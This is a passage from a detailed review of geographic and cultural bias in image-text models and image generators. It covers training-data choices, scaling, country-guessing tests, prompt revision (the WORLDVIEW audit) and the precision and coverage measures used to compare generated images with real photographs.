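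With global data, however, the translated version lost 2.1 points on ImageNet and 5.3 on the COCO test. Both tests consist mostly of Western pictures, but that bias doesn't fully explain the losses, because accuracy on Dollar Street also fell for North America and Europe. Users there would therefore get a less accurate model. Because the training set was fixed at 10 billion pairs, every picture with a foreign-language caption replaced one with an English caption.

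Pouget and colleagues looked for a way to avoid this trade-off by changing the order of training:

| Training data | Landmarks (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8 | 70.4 |
| Translated global data, then English for the last sixth | 45.9 | 70.3 |
| English, then translated global data for the last sixth | 46.2 | 68.5 |
| Both mixed throughout, with five parts English to one part global | 46.4 | 70.3 |
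| Translated global data only | 49.5 | 68.2 |

They propose training on global data first and finishing with a short period on English data. The resulting model matches the English-only model on ImageNet and beats it by 2.1 points on landmarks. That is less than half of the 5.6-point gain from global data, so a developer who cares mainly about landmarks outside the West would do better to skip the English stage. Mixing the data throughout training works at least as well, but it requires training a new model, which takes more than 12 times as much compute as briefly retraining an existing one. These comparisons are for landmarks, and it is unclear how much of the reduction in the income gap would remain after the English stage.

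The researchers also tested whether quality filtering changed these results. They removed about 60% of the pairs using a model trained on global data, so that the filter would not favour English. Models trained on translated global data still scored higher on Dollar Street than those trained on English-only data (48.3% versus 46.1%), and their deficit on ImageNet shrank to 0.6 points. The models in this test trained on a tenth as much data, so the smaller ImageNet gap may not hold in full-length training.

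### Giving smaller languages more weight

Languages remain unevenly represented even when a dataset is not filtered by language. Wang and colleagues collected 100 billion image-text pairs without a language filter, and 35% of the pages were in English. Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Hebrew, Maori, Swahili and Telugu together accounted for 0.8%. In a rebalancing experiment, the researchers raised each of these seven languages to 1% of the training examples and drew the remaining 93% from the original data.

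Wang and colleagues tested the result by having the model match images with captions in each language. Averaged over the seven languages, the error rate fell from 75.0% to 70.1%, while for the larger languages it rose only from 45.4% to 45.8%. The error rate for finding the right Swahili caption for an image fell from 79.5% to 65.8%. ImageNet error rose by 0.3 points.

The benefit did not extend to recognising household objects, as the error rate on Dollar Street was 49.0% before rebalancing and 49.2% after. The income gap narrowed from 30.4 to 27.8 points, but mostly because the error rate rose by 1.7 points in the richest homes; it fell by only 0.9 in the poorest. In the same experiment with 10 billion pairs, the gap widened slightly. Rebalancing also repeats existing pictures rather than adding new ones. Maori made up 0.001% of the data, so raising it to 1% meant showing the model each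 Maori pair about a thousand times as often.

Developers have since used more multilingual data in their main models. Google's SigLIP 2 (2025) learned from captions in many languages, although most of its training pairs came from English pages. Meta went further and trained Meta CLIP 2 (2025) on captions from around the world. It reported that the largest version did slightly better on ImageNet than an English-only counterpart. This version was trained for longer, so Meta could add pairs in other languages without reducing the number of English ones. The trade-off that Pouget and colleagues found may therefore come largely from their fixed training budget, and a company that can afford more computing may be able to avoid it. A good ImageNet score does not show whether either model works better on images from poorer homes.

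### From one billion to a hundred billion pairs

A simpler remedy would be to collect more images overall. If only one image in 10,000 comes from a given country, a dataset of a billion images includes 100,000 from that country, and a dataset of 100 billion includes 10 million. The country's share is the same, but the model trains on many more images of, for example, its kitchens.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training SigLIP models of three sizes on their full set of 100 billion pairs and on random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion. Every model saw 100 billion examples, so those trained on the smallest sample went through it 100 times. Models of the same size therefore used the same amount of computing, and any difference between them should come from the variety of the data.

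| | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error rate on Dollar Street, large model (%)** | | | |
| Guessing the country | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| Recognising the object | 50.0 | 48.6 | 47.4 |
| **Income gap on Dollar Street (points)** | | | |
| Small model | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Medium model | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Large model | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| **Regional gap on GeoDE (points)** | | | |
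| Small model | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Medium model | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Large model | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the largest dataset brings significant gains in "cultural diversity" but does little for the usual Western benchmarks. Their cultural tasks include both guessing where a photograph comes from and recognising what it shows, and the gains are much larger for guessing the location. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs reduced the error rate, averaged across the three models, by 3.6 points for guessing countries and regions, 1.2 points for recognising landmarks, and 0.2 points for recognising objects in Dollar Street and GeoDE. The medium model became worse on Dollar Street.

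They also conclude that scale reduces disparity. On Dollar Street, this is true only of the small model, whose gap fell by 3.5 points, and about 1 point of that came from lower accuracy in the richest homes. The medium model's gap grew slightly, and the large model's barely changed. A hundredfold increase in data raised the large model's accuracy by 1.8 points in the poorest homes and 1.6 in the richest. It still failed on about two-thirds of the photographs from the poorest homes.

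Chance could explain the smaller changes in the gap. Pouget and colleagues tested on 4,307 Dollar Street photographs, and if Wang and colleagues used the same ones, each income group has about 1,100. The margin of error for a single group's accuracy would then be about 3 points, and wider after accounting for photographs that come from the same home. Comparing models on the same photographs is more precise, but a half-point change in the gap still means very little.

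Ill-fitting labels may also limit what more data can do, because the test matched 96 Dollar Street topics to ImageNet's categories.

The claim is stronger for regions. On GeoDE, the gap between the best and worst regions was smaller with 100 billion pairs than with 1 billion for all three models, although two of them had a larger gap at 10 billion. The small model's accuracy fell in every region, and its gap shrank only because accuracy fell slightly more in Europe than in Africa. The other two models made fewer errors in every region, but the ratio of errors in Africa to errors in Europe hardly changed. The large model made 1.75 times as many errors on African photographs as on European ones with 1 billion pairs, and 1.71 times as many with 100 billion. The medium model's ratio rose from 1.66 to 1.75.

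### Guessing the country and recognising the soap

Pouget and colleagues introduced country guessing as a measure of cultural diversity, and it accounts for much of the apparent benefit of scale. The test takes a trained model's image features and adds a simple linear classifier on top. For ten labelled photographs per country, each with features $v_i$ and a vector $c_i$ that marks its country, it finds the weights W that minimise

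$$\sum_i \lVert W v_i - c_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

where λ sets a penalty on large weights. The model itself does not change, and its text side plays no part. The result shows how much information about place the image features contain.

That information can come from almost anything in the picture, such as electrical sockets, window frames or lettering on a packet. A model might use the wall behind the Nepali soap to place it in Nepal and still label it "food". Recognition requires nearly the opposite ability, because the model has to give the same answer for soap in Nepal and in Britain even though the pictures differ. Knowing the place could in principle help, for instance by making a bare block more likely to be soap than cheese, but only if the model had learned that connection.

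In the experiments, too, models that were better at guessing the country were not always better at recognising objects. Among the filtered datasets, the one from the other classifier produced the best recognition of Dollar Street objects but by far the worst country guessing. When Wang and colleagues increased the medium model's data from 10 to 100 billion pairs, its country errors fell by 5.8 points while its object errors rose by 0.9. In Pouget and colleagues' study, untranslated captions led to slightly better country guessing than translated ones (21.5% against 20.4%) but worse object recognition. A developer who chose training data by country guessing could easily pick a dataset that worked no better for poorer homes.

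Guessing the country may also be easier than it looks. Pouget and colleagues shuffled GeoDE's photographs before dividing them into training and test sets, so one contributor's pictures could end up in both. For Dollar Street, they report the size of each set but do not mention keeping each home's photographs together. If a home appears in both sets, the classifier can recognize its walls and floor instead of learning what is typical of the country. Dividing the photographs by home would show how much of the improvement remains.

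## Prompting an image generator: unnamed places, named places and hidden rewriting

Image generators learn from the same kinds of web images and captions as recognition models, so a shortage of pictures from some countries should affect them too. Researchers test generators with prompts instead of labelled photographs, and small choices in the prompts can change the result.

### Designing the prompts

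The simplest test uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they name a place, such as "a kitchen" and "a kitchen in Kenya". The first shows the generator's default kitchen, and the second shows how it depicts one in Kenya. If the wording differs in any other way, the auditor can't tell how much of the difference between the pictures comes from the place name.

The objects should look different from place to place, which makes kitchens a good choice and rules out the sky. Flags vary too, but they are a bad choice because a picture of a flag usually matches only one country. Naming the country would therefore improve the match almost everywhere, even for a generator with no geographic bias.

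The language of the prompt can also affect the picture. Comparing "a kitchen" in English with "a kitchen in China" in Chinese changes both the language and the place. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, separated the two by writing every prompt in English and Chinese and running each version with no country named, with the United States named and with China named.

An audit also needs enough pictures for each prompt. If 77% of generated pictures of Nigerian cars show a dirt or gravel road, as in *GeoDiv*, an auditor who generates only four has a 35% chance of seeing no other kind of road. With 100 pictures, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. Some audits instead generate one picture for each of hundreds of prompts. That can give a good average for a country, but it doesn't show how much the pictures for any single prompt vary.

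A seed is a number that determines the random noise a picture starts from. With the same seed, both prompts in a pair start from the same noise, so any difference between the two pictures comes from the words. One seed gives only one example of that difference, so it is better to repeat the pair with many seeds. Lyu and colleagues fixed the seed for the open models and for Google's Nano Banana 2, but not for OpenAI's GPT Image 2 or Microsoft's MAI-Image. Without a fixed seed, averaging out chance requires more pictures.

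### Comparing the pictures with people's surroundings

In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate how well generated pictures reflected their surroundings, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent"). The pictures showed ten common things: a city, beach, house, festival, road, dress, flag, park, wedding and kitchen. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion each generated two pictures of every item from a prompt that named no country and two from a prompt that named the participant's country.

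| Participants' country | No country named | Country named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 | +0.19 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 | +0.50 |
| South Africa | 2.74 | 3.25 | +0.51 |
| Finland | 2.03 | 3.62 | +1.59 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 | +1.60 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 | +1.49 |
| Average of all 27 | 2.39 | 3.49 | +1.10 |

When the prompt named no country, the pictures matched the United States best and India second best, and the other 25 countries all scored below 3. The default was especially American for houses, with DALL-E 2's houses averaging 3.95 in the United States and Canada and 2.09 elsewhere.

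India's high score is surprising, since only about 2% of the images that Shankar and colleagues could locate came from there. Basu and colleagues suggest that populous countries supply more training images, and found a correlation of 0.64 between a country's score and its population. But India and the United States, the two most populous countries in the sample, have the two highest scores, so they probably account for much of that correlation. Indian participants may also have rated more generously, or the people who take online surveys there may live in places that look more like the pictures. The order of the top two is uncertain because their margins of error overlap.

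Comparing the same people's ratings with and without the country name avoids most of these problems. Naming the country raised the average rating by 1.44 points for DALL-E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion. Americans' ratings rose least because prompts without a country name already produced roughly American pictures. However, the prompts that named a country also asked for a "typical" house or kitchen, and the list included flags, so the effect of the name alone may be somewhat smaller than these increases.

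The scores did not correlate with income per person (−0.03), but the sample includes hardly any poor countries. Basu and colleagues tried to recruit in 88 countries but received only three responses from Kenya, two from Nigeria and none from Ethiopia. South Africa is the only African country in the results.

Both generators date from 2022 and are several generations old. The best evidence on current defaults comes from Lyu and colleagues, who tested six systems on 960 social scenes, such as a teacher and students talking in a classroom. Vision-language models (which have biases of their own) judged which social values each picture expressed, for example whether the teacher and students appeared as equals. The researchers turned these judgements into six scores from −1 to 1. Adding the United States to an English prompt changed none of the scores by more than 0.06 on average, while replacing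 the United States with China raised the score for hierarchy by 0.31. Pictures from prompts that named no country were generally closer to the American ones than to the Chinese ones. Lyu and colleagues didn't test any European country, so the default could be just as close to France or Sweden. The scores also don't cover the houses or roads in the pictures.

A default can also depend on the adjectives in a prompt. According to *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025), Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave 99% of its pictures a Western setting when the prompt described a place with words such as "rich" or "peaceful". With words such as "poor" or "ugly", 33% were Western and 37% African. Google's image search results for the positive words were more varied, with 62% Western, but apparently none were African.

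### When a named place still comes out wrong

Naming a place in the prompt may produce recognisable but narrow pictures of it. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), Ugandan participants saw only rural scenes and poorer people, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. They judged 60% of the pictures of their country demeaning.

Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*, had people from ten countries compare generated images of landmarks, clothes and food from their own country with real photographs. Ethiopia and Azerbaijan mostly ranked in the lower half for overall similarity. But China often ranked last or close to it, even though there are many Chinese pictures online, so a lack of data can't fully explain the low rankings. Each country had three annotators, so some of the differences may also reflect how strictly they judged.

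### The dispute over the right default

People who agree that the default shouldn't always be American still disagree about what should replace it.

If everyone should count equally, the pictures could be distributed across countries by population, with more than one kitchen in six from India. This requires no information about the user and suits large collections, such as training images. It works less well for someone who wants one picture. A Finnish user would get a Finnish kitchen about once in 1,500 attempts. Population is also a poor guide to where some things are found, since landlocked countries have no sea beaches.

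A generator with a perfect population mix would therefore score badly in Finland on the question Basu and colleagues asked, so low scores in most countries do not by themselves show an unfair default. The United States scored much higher than nearly every other country, which is better evidence of a bias towards it.

Another possibility is to match the user's location. Someone in Lagos who needs a street scene for a shop's leaflet probably wants a Nigerian street, and Americans already get an American one without naming their country. But the developer would have to collect or guess the user's location, and many people want pictures of somewhere else. And if the generator can only draw Uganda as rural, a user in Kampala would get that stereotype without even naming the country.

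A developer could also aim for the variety of real scenes, so that repeated requests for a kitchen produce images of gas stoves, wood fires and shared kitchens. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) proposes that systems consider producing a range of images covering the different meanings of a vague prompt. No single kind of kitchen would then appear to be the normal one. But the developer would still have to decide how common each kind should be, and a user who generates only one picture won't see the variety.

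The system could instead ask the user. The assistant in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) decides before making a picture whether to ask another question about details that might matter. Asking respects the user's choice, and a question about the country may take only a few seconds to answer. But the simulated users there have a complete description of the image they want, whereas a real person who asks for a car may not have thought about the road. Asking also can't help when a program sends the prompts, and it doesn't protect the people in the picture.

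An invented example shows how much the choice of standard matters. Suppose country A has 60% of the world's people, B has 30% and C has 10%, and in each country half the kitchens have gas stoves and half have wood fires. Two generators each draw 100 kitchens:

| Standard | 60 from A, 30 from B, 10 from C, all with gas stoves | 100 from C, half with gas stoves and half with wood fires |
|---|---|---|
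| World's population | Pass | Fail: no pictures from A or B |
| Location of a user in C | Fail: 90 pictures from elsewhere | Pass |
| Variety of real stoves | Fail: no wood fires | Pass |

An auditor who reported only the population standard would call the first generator fair and the second biased, but an auditor who tested with users in C would conclude the opposite. No one can judge from the pictures whether the system should have asked the user.

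### The effect of the prompt's language

A developer who wanted to match the user's surroundings could use the prompt's language as a clue, but an imprecise one, because a Spanish prompt could come from Mexico or Spain. Generators also sometimes give the language too much weight already.

Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, tested this with seven open models, most of them from 2024 or earlier. They combined 171 cultural identities with 14 languages, so that a prompt might ask in Finnish for a photo of a German person. The picture should look German, but the language might pull it towards Finland. Their score compares these two influences:

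$$\text{SoS} = \cos(\text{sem}_c, e_o) - \cos(\text{sur}_l, e_o)$$

Here $e_o$ is a vector that represents the picture. The vector $\text{sem}_c$ is the average for all pictures of people from culture c, whatever the prompt language, and $\text{sur}_l$ is the average for all pictures from prompts in language l, whatever the culture. A negative score means the picture is closer to the average for its prompt language than to the average for the named culture.

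The average score was negative for six of the seven models. Finnish prompts often led to snowy forests, and more than 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures from Amharic prompts had descriptions with words such as "arid" or "sandy". The exception was AltDiffusion, which had been trained on several languages. In Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its training did not cover, the prompt's language still tended to influence the pictures more than its content did. This suggests that a model with little knowledge of Finnish detects that the text is Finnish but misses much of its meaning. Holtermann and colleagues repeated the test in seven languages with houses, and the scores correlated strongly with those for people (0.88).

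Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Where Culture Fades*, describe nearly the opposite problem. Prompts in other languages often produced culturally neutral or English-leaning pictures, which they traced to cultural knowledge that the models had but did not activate strongly enough. The two results may differ only because the studies used different models and prompts, but together they make it hard to predict what switching languages will do.

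Changing the prompt language had very little effect in the newer systems that Lyu and colleagues tested. Switching from English to Chinese changed the value scores by a median of 0.07, and the English and Chinese pictures in their examples had similar content and composition. However, they left the open models out of the Hindi and Thai tests because those models often failed to draw the requested scene. The small effect therefore applies to languages that a system handles well.

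Some influence of the prompt's language on the image may be desirable. Holtermann and colleagues argue that a prompt for the president's house could reasonably produce a different building in each language, but that a medieval knight should look the same in all of them.

### What happens to a prompt before the picture

In many commercial systems, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the image model, usually adding a lot of detail. This step is called prompt revision. Users typically can't turn it off, and they can see the revised prompt only through the API, if at all. Auditors who examine only the images can't tell whether a stereotype came from the revision or from the image model.

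Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked DALL-E 3 for a couple cooking at home in each of 208 countries. DALL-E 3's prompt revision added the word "traditional" to 88% of the prompts, and 53% of the pictures showed someone in traditional clothing. The word did not always refer to clothes; the revised prompt for a Saudi couple mentioned a traditional dish as well as traditional attire.

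When Alsudais asked for images of people playing soccer in a park, 4% of the revised prompts contained the word "traditional", but 27% of the images showed traditional clothing. The image model probably added some of this clothing itself, although a revised prompt can also name a traditional garment without using the word "traditional".

### An audit of the revised prompts

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) studied this step on a larger scale. Its benchmark, WORLDVIEW, starts from 280 short English prompts about everyday life, such as "a living room". The researchers added a place to each prompt and translated it for 31 combinations of language and place, such as Italian for Switzerland. Including the originals, the benchmark has 8,960 prompts in 15 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately.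 They ran the prompts through DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026.

The revisions could be elaborate. They added the Sydney Opera House in the background and a koala in the foreground to "An opposition politician in Australia", and snow-dusted buildings and a flag motif to "A lawyer in Finland".

Urman and colleagues first measured how far naming a place moved the revised prompt away from the default. For a prompt p, a system m and a context c (a language and place), the contextual markedness score is

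$$\text{CMS}(p,m,c) = 1 - \cos\big(e(p,m,\varnothing),\, e(p,m,c)\big)$$

where e converts a revised prompt into a vector and ∅ means that the original was in English and named no place. A score of 0 means the two revised prompts have the same vector. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland with Finnish prompts reached 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African contexts also scored high.

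A high score isn't necessarily bad, because a kitchen in Egypt should differ from one with no country named. The low score for the United States suggests that the systems' default scenes are roughly American. But the American and British prompts were in English, like the default, while most of the others changed the language as well as the place. Part of Finland's score may therefore come from translation. Germany had the third-lowest score with German prompts, so language can't explain the whole ranking. Two revisions of the same prompt would also differ slightly, so part of even the American score could be chance.

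The cultural flattening score measures whether a system adds the same few words to prompts about very different things. The researchers collected the words that each revision had inserted, removed place names, and found the words that were common in one context but rare in the others. They then averaged two shares:

$$\text{CFS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{distinctive words}}{\text{all different words inserted}} + \frac{\text{prompts with a top-ten word}}{\text{all prompts}}\right)$$

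The first share is called prevalence. The second is called spread, and its top-ten words are the ten most distinctive ones for that context.

Swiss and Nordic contexts had the highest scores, up to 0.55 for Finland with Swedish prompts. Only 15% to 22% of the inserted words were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts. The inserted words included "alps", "chalet" and "fondue" for Switzerland and "snow" and "birch" for Finland, even in prompts about advertising or politics. They also included "pyramid" for Egypt and "sombrero" for Mexico. The United States, Germany and Romania scored lowest on average.

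The ranking depends partly on the formula. Urman and colleagues write that only high prevalence combined with high spread indicates flattening, and that they chose the ordinary average to penalise an imbalance between the two. A geometric mean (the square root of the product) would do that better. A context with 18% prevalence and 86% spread scores 0.52 on the ordinary average, ahead of one with 40% and 50%, which scores 0.45. With a geometric mean, the first falls to 0.39 and the second stays at 0.45. The Swiss and Nordic contexts might not come first under that formula, though their images would still repeat chalets and snow.

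The score also measures repetition rather than harm. Imagen's ten most distinctive words for Cameroon included "palm" and "mud", and a mud house in an unrelated scene probably does more harm than a chalet. Cameroon is the benchmark's only sub-Saharan context, so the results can't show how the systems treat the region that often fares worst in other audits.

### Testing whether the revision causes the stereotypes

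Stereotypes in the revised prompts and in the pictures could both come from the training data. To test whether the revision itself had an effect, Urman and colleagues gave GPT-Image's original and revised prompts to two open models that do not revise prompts, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2. They used English prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. A vision-language model then described the pictures, and the researchers counted the words in its descriptions.

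| Word in the description | FLUX.2, original | FLUX.2, revised | SDXL, original | SDXL, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "union" (as in Union Jack), United Kingdom | 11.7% | 40.1% | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| "decker" (as in double-decker), United Kingdom | 5.5% | 16.1% | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| "desert", Australia | 0.0% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 9.6% |

Each model received both versions of the same prompts with the same settings, so the rewriting must have caused these increases. This is strong evidence that prompt revision can add stereotypes by itself. Average flattening of the descriptions also rose by about 16% for both models. It rose most for the United Kingdom and very little for India or the United States.

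India was a partial exception because FLUX.2 drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts. The revision added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. With SDXL, the word "unpaved" appeared in 6.7% of the Indian descriptions before the revision and in none after it. The revision replaced one narrow view of India with another that perhaps looked less poor.

Prompt revision is far from the only source of stereotypes. In the three commercial systems, only 33% to 46% of the most distinctive words in the picture descriptions were also distinctive in the revised prompts. The causal test used revisions from only one language model, the small GPT-5.4 nano.

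Urman and colleagues extended the test to languages other than English, using Switzerland. They compared pictures from translated prompts, from English prompts with "in Switzerland" added, and from GPT-Image's revisions of those English prompts. The revisions added fondue and lederhosen, while translation mostly added words with no cultural meaning, such as "billboard". With SDXL, pictures from the revised prompts had a median distance of 0.78 from pictures whose prompts named no place. This figure is hard to interpret because SDXL's Indian pictures in the main test had a distance of 0.775 without any revision. The added words are better evidence than the distance, although they come from only one country.

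The effect can also differ between revision models. Lyu and colleagues ran two open generators with and without their own rewriting tools, and scored how much the pictures favoured certainty over ambiguity. One tool raised its generator's score from −0.36 to 0.18, while the other lowered its generator's score from 0.41 to 0.14. One prompt described a person who had chosen between a family celebration and a personal plan. The revision dropped the family and put the person on a mountain summit with outstretched arms.

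Outside researchers can study this step only if companies let them see the revised prompts. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's system, but around March 2026 it began returning an empty field in place of the revised prompt.

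## Comparing generated images with real photographs

Counting chalets or dirt roads shows how often a generator produces them, but not how common they are in the country. One way to find out is to compare the generated pictures with real photographs from the same place. *DIG In* (Hall, Ross and colleagues, 2023) checks whether each generated picture resembles some real photograph, and whether each real photograph resembles some generated picture. A generator that produces only dirt roads can do well on the first check, because some real roads are dirt, but it will do badly on the second.

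### Precision and coverage

Hall and colleagues ran every image through Inception, an older classifier trained on ImageNet, and kept its features instead of its label. Each image then becomes a point in a space where similar pictures should lie close together. Around each real photograph $x_j$, the method draws a sphere whose radius $r_j$ is the distance to the k-th nearest other real photograph (here k is 3). With N real photographs and M generated images $g_i$,

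$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\lVert g_i - x_j\rVert \le r_j \text{ for some } j\,\big]$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\lVert g_i - x_j\rVert \le r_j \text{ for some } i\,\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one sphere, and coverage is the share of spheres that contain at least one generated image.

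Suppose an auditor has six photographs of cars from one region and a single feature, which measures how built-up the surroundings are. One photograph shows a desert track and has a value of 0. The other five show towns, at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. With k = 1, the desert photograph has a radius of 6 and each town photograph has a radius of 1. Two generators draw five cars each:

| | Generated images at | Precision | Coverage |
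|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 | 5/5 = 100% | 1/6 = 17% |
| Generator B | 2, 6.5, 8.5, 10.5, 14 | 4/5 = 80% | 6/6 = 100% |

Generator A has the higher precision even though it never draws a town. Its score is also inflated, because the desert photograph is so far from the other photographs that its sphere includes the generated image at 4, which isn't much like any of them.

Neither measure detects whether a generator produces different kinds of scene in the wrong proportions. If a third generator produced 97 pictures at 2 and one each at 6.5, 8.5 and 10.5, its precision and coverage would both be 100%. A user who asked it for a few pictures would almost certainly see only desert, although five of the six real photographs show towns.

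Researchers often pair precision with recall, which is the share of real photographs that fall inside spheres drawn around the generated images. Hall and colleagues avoided recall because a few strange pictures can inflate it. In the example, Generator A has a recall of 0%. If it also produced one garbled picture at 20, that picture's sphere would reach down to 4 and include all five towns, raising recall to 83% while coverage stayed at 17%.

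This also happens with real models. In *Increasing the Utility of Synthetic Images through Chamfer Guidance*, Dall’Asen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with GeoDE's photographs at several levels of guidance, a setting that controls how closely a picture follows the prompt. At the lowest level, recall was 61% and coverage 16%. With slightly more guidance, recall fell to 49% and coverage rose to 23%.

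Even a perfect generator would not reach 100% coverage. If its images were as varied and as numerous as the real photographs, each neighbour of a real photograph would be equally likely to be real or generated. The sphere around a photograph contains no generated image only if its three nearest neighbours are all real, which happens one time in eight. Expected coverage is therefore at most about 87.5%, unless the generator copies the photographs. Precision has no simple benchmark like this, so an auditor should also score a second set of real photographs to see what a good result looks like.

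### Results by region and object

For their main test, Hall and colleagues used about 29,000 photographs from GeoDE, with 180 of each of 27 objects from each of six regions. They matched these with equal numbers of images generated in May and June 2023 by five models. Three were versions of Stable Diffusion: the open 1.5 and 2.1, and a variant of 2.1 sold through a paid service for artistic work. The other two were the open model GLIDE and a paid model that used the same method as DALL-E 2. Each prompt named the object alone, the object and a region ("car in Africa"), or the object and a country.

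When the prompt named no place, the scores were similar for every region, so the default pictures were not especially close to any one region's photographs. This seems to conflict with the American default found in people's ratings, but GeoDE's main countries don't include the United States, and many of its objects, such as toothbrushes, are probably harder to link to a country than houses are.

When the prompt named a region, images for Africa, West Asia and East Asia tended to have lower precision and coverage than those for Europe and the Americas. Naming the region also lowered both overall for four of the five models. Nearly all the cars generated for Africa were boxy SUVs in rural or desert-like settings, which are rare among GeoDE's African photographs.

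Naming a country instead of a region in the prompt raised coverage for most regions with every model except GLIDE, usually with little loss of precision. Generated images of cars in African countries now included sedans and showed more infrastructure in the surroundings. Part of this improvement may come from the experiment's design, because each region's images came from three different prompts instead of one, and those prompts named the three countries with the most photographs in the reference set.

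Dall'Asen and colleagues later published figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5, using *DIG In*'s code and prompts that named the region. The worst region is the one with the lowest harmonic mean of precision and coverage.

| Real photographs | Features from | Precision, average | Precision, worst region | Coverage, average | Coverage, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDE | Inception | 45.9% | 37.8% (Africa) | 37.4% | 31.9% (Africa) |
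| GeoDE | DINOv2 | 34.5% | 28.4% (Africa) | 10.9% | 8.1% (Africa) |
| Dollar Street | Inception | 50.4% | 50.4% (Asia) | 44.7% | 39.8% (Asia) |

When Inception's features were used to compare images, more than two-thirds of the African photographs in GeoDE had no generated image near them. Across all regions, the average share of photographs with a generated image nearby was also far below the 87.5% that a perfect generator would reach. The model therefore fails to show the variety of real objects across regions, with an additional gap of a few percentage points between them.

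The differences were larger for some objects. When the prompt named a region, a single model's precision for stoves differed between regions by as much as 70%. Two of the models drew freestanding stoves or fireplaces indoors for Europe, and mostly rudimentary outdoor stoves for Africa and West Asia. They also tended to show bags on cobbled pavements for Europe and in rural areas for Africa. With 180 photographs per object and region, a coverage score has a margin of error of about 7 points, so small differences between objects could be due to chance.

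Some low scores came from the real photographs. Coverage for dogs was lower in West Asia even when the prompt named no place, apparently because many of the photographs from there show a dog lying by grass, seen from above. The lower score therefore reflects how contributors took the pictures more than how the region's dogs look.

Generated images can also leave out the requested object. Hall and colleagues checked for this by computing the CLIP score between each image and the object's name alone. They reported the 10th-percentile score, where failures are easiest to see. Naming a region in the prompt lowered this score for all the models. When asked for a bag, the paid version of Stable Diffusion often generated an outdoor scene without one, and prompts that named a country often produced bags decorated with its flag.

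Stable Diffusion may have learned little from its training captions about prompts that pair an object with a place. The researchers searched about 14.8 million image-text pairs from LAION-2B-en, part of the model's training data, and found fewer than 50 captions that combined "car" or "bag" with "Africa" or "Europe". At that rate, the whole dataset of about 2 billion pairs would contain fewer than 7,000 such captions. Many of the matching images showed colourful, vibrant places.

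### Whether newer generators do better

Both versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1 tended to have lower precision and coverage than the older 1.5, although the newer model had trained on more data. Hall and colleagues conclude that progress in image quality may have worsened geographic representation. They suggest that extra training on attractive pictures made the newer model's images less like ordinary photographs. This is plausible, but they compared only two generations of one model family and did not test the effect of that training separately.

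In *EvalGIM*, Hall, Mañas and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL and 3. They found that version 3 reversed most of the earlier decline, except in coverage for Africa, which was still lower than with version 1.5. Precision had improved more for Southeast Asia and Europe than for West Asia and Africa. Newer models are therefore not always worse at representing regions, but Africa seems to have gained least.

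These numbers come from older models. The geographic tests Dall’Asen and colleagues ran in 2025 still used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022. No one appears to have published precision and coverage scores by region for current commercial systems such as GPT Image 2 or Nano Banana 2.

Research on variety in general suggests what such a test might find. In *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency*, Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2025) tested generators up to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX on photographs without regional labels. The generated pictures were still less varied than real ones unless a language model first expanded each prompt into many different ones. The pictures could then become even more varied than the real ones, but precision fell. A commercial system that rewrites prompts might therefore produce pictures of Nigerian cars that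 are more varied but look less like photographs of real ones.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a reason why short prompts give narrow results. Suppose a model has learned only from specific captions such as "white cat" and "black cat", and a user asks for "cat". At each step, the model has to choose a direction s in which to change the unfinished picture z. The correct direction is a weighted average:

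$$s(z \mid \text{cat}) = w\,s(z \mid \text{white cat}) + (1-w)\,s(z \mid \text{black cat})$$

$$w = \frac{p(z \mid \text{white cat})}{p(z \mid \text{white cat}) + p(z \mid \text{black cat})}$$

The weight w makes a picture that is already turning into a white cat continue that way. A diffusion model learns the directions but not the probabilities p, so it may blend the two and produce something in between. In a small experiment with points in a plane instead of pictures, a model trained on specific labels with strong guidance produced an effective 1.03 kinds of "cat", compared with 1.82 in the data. The problem was much milder without guidance.

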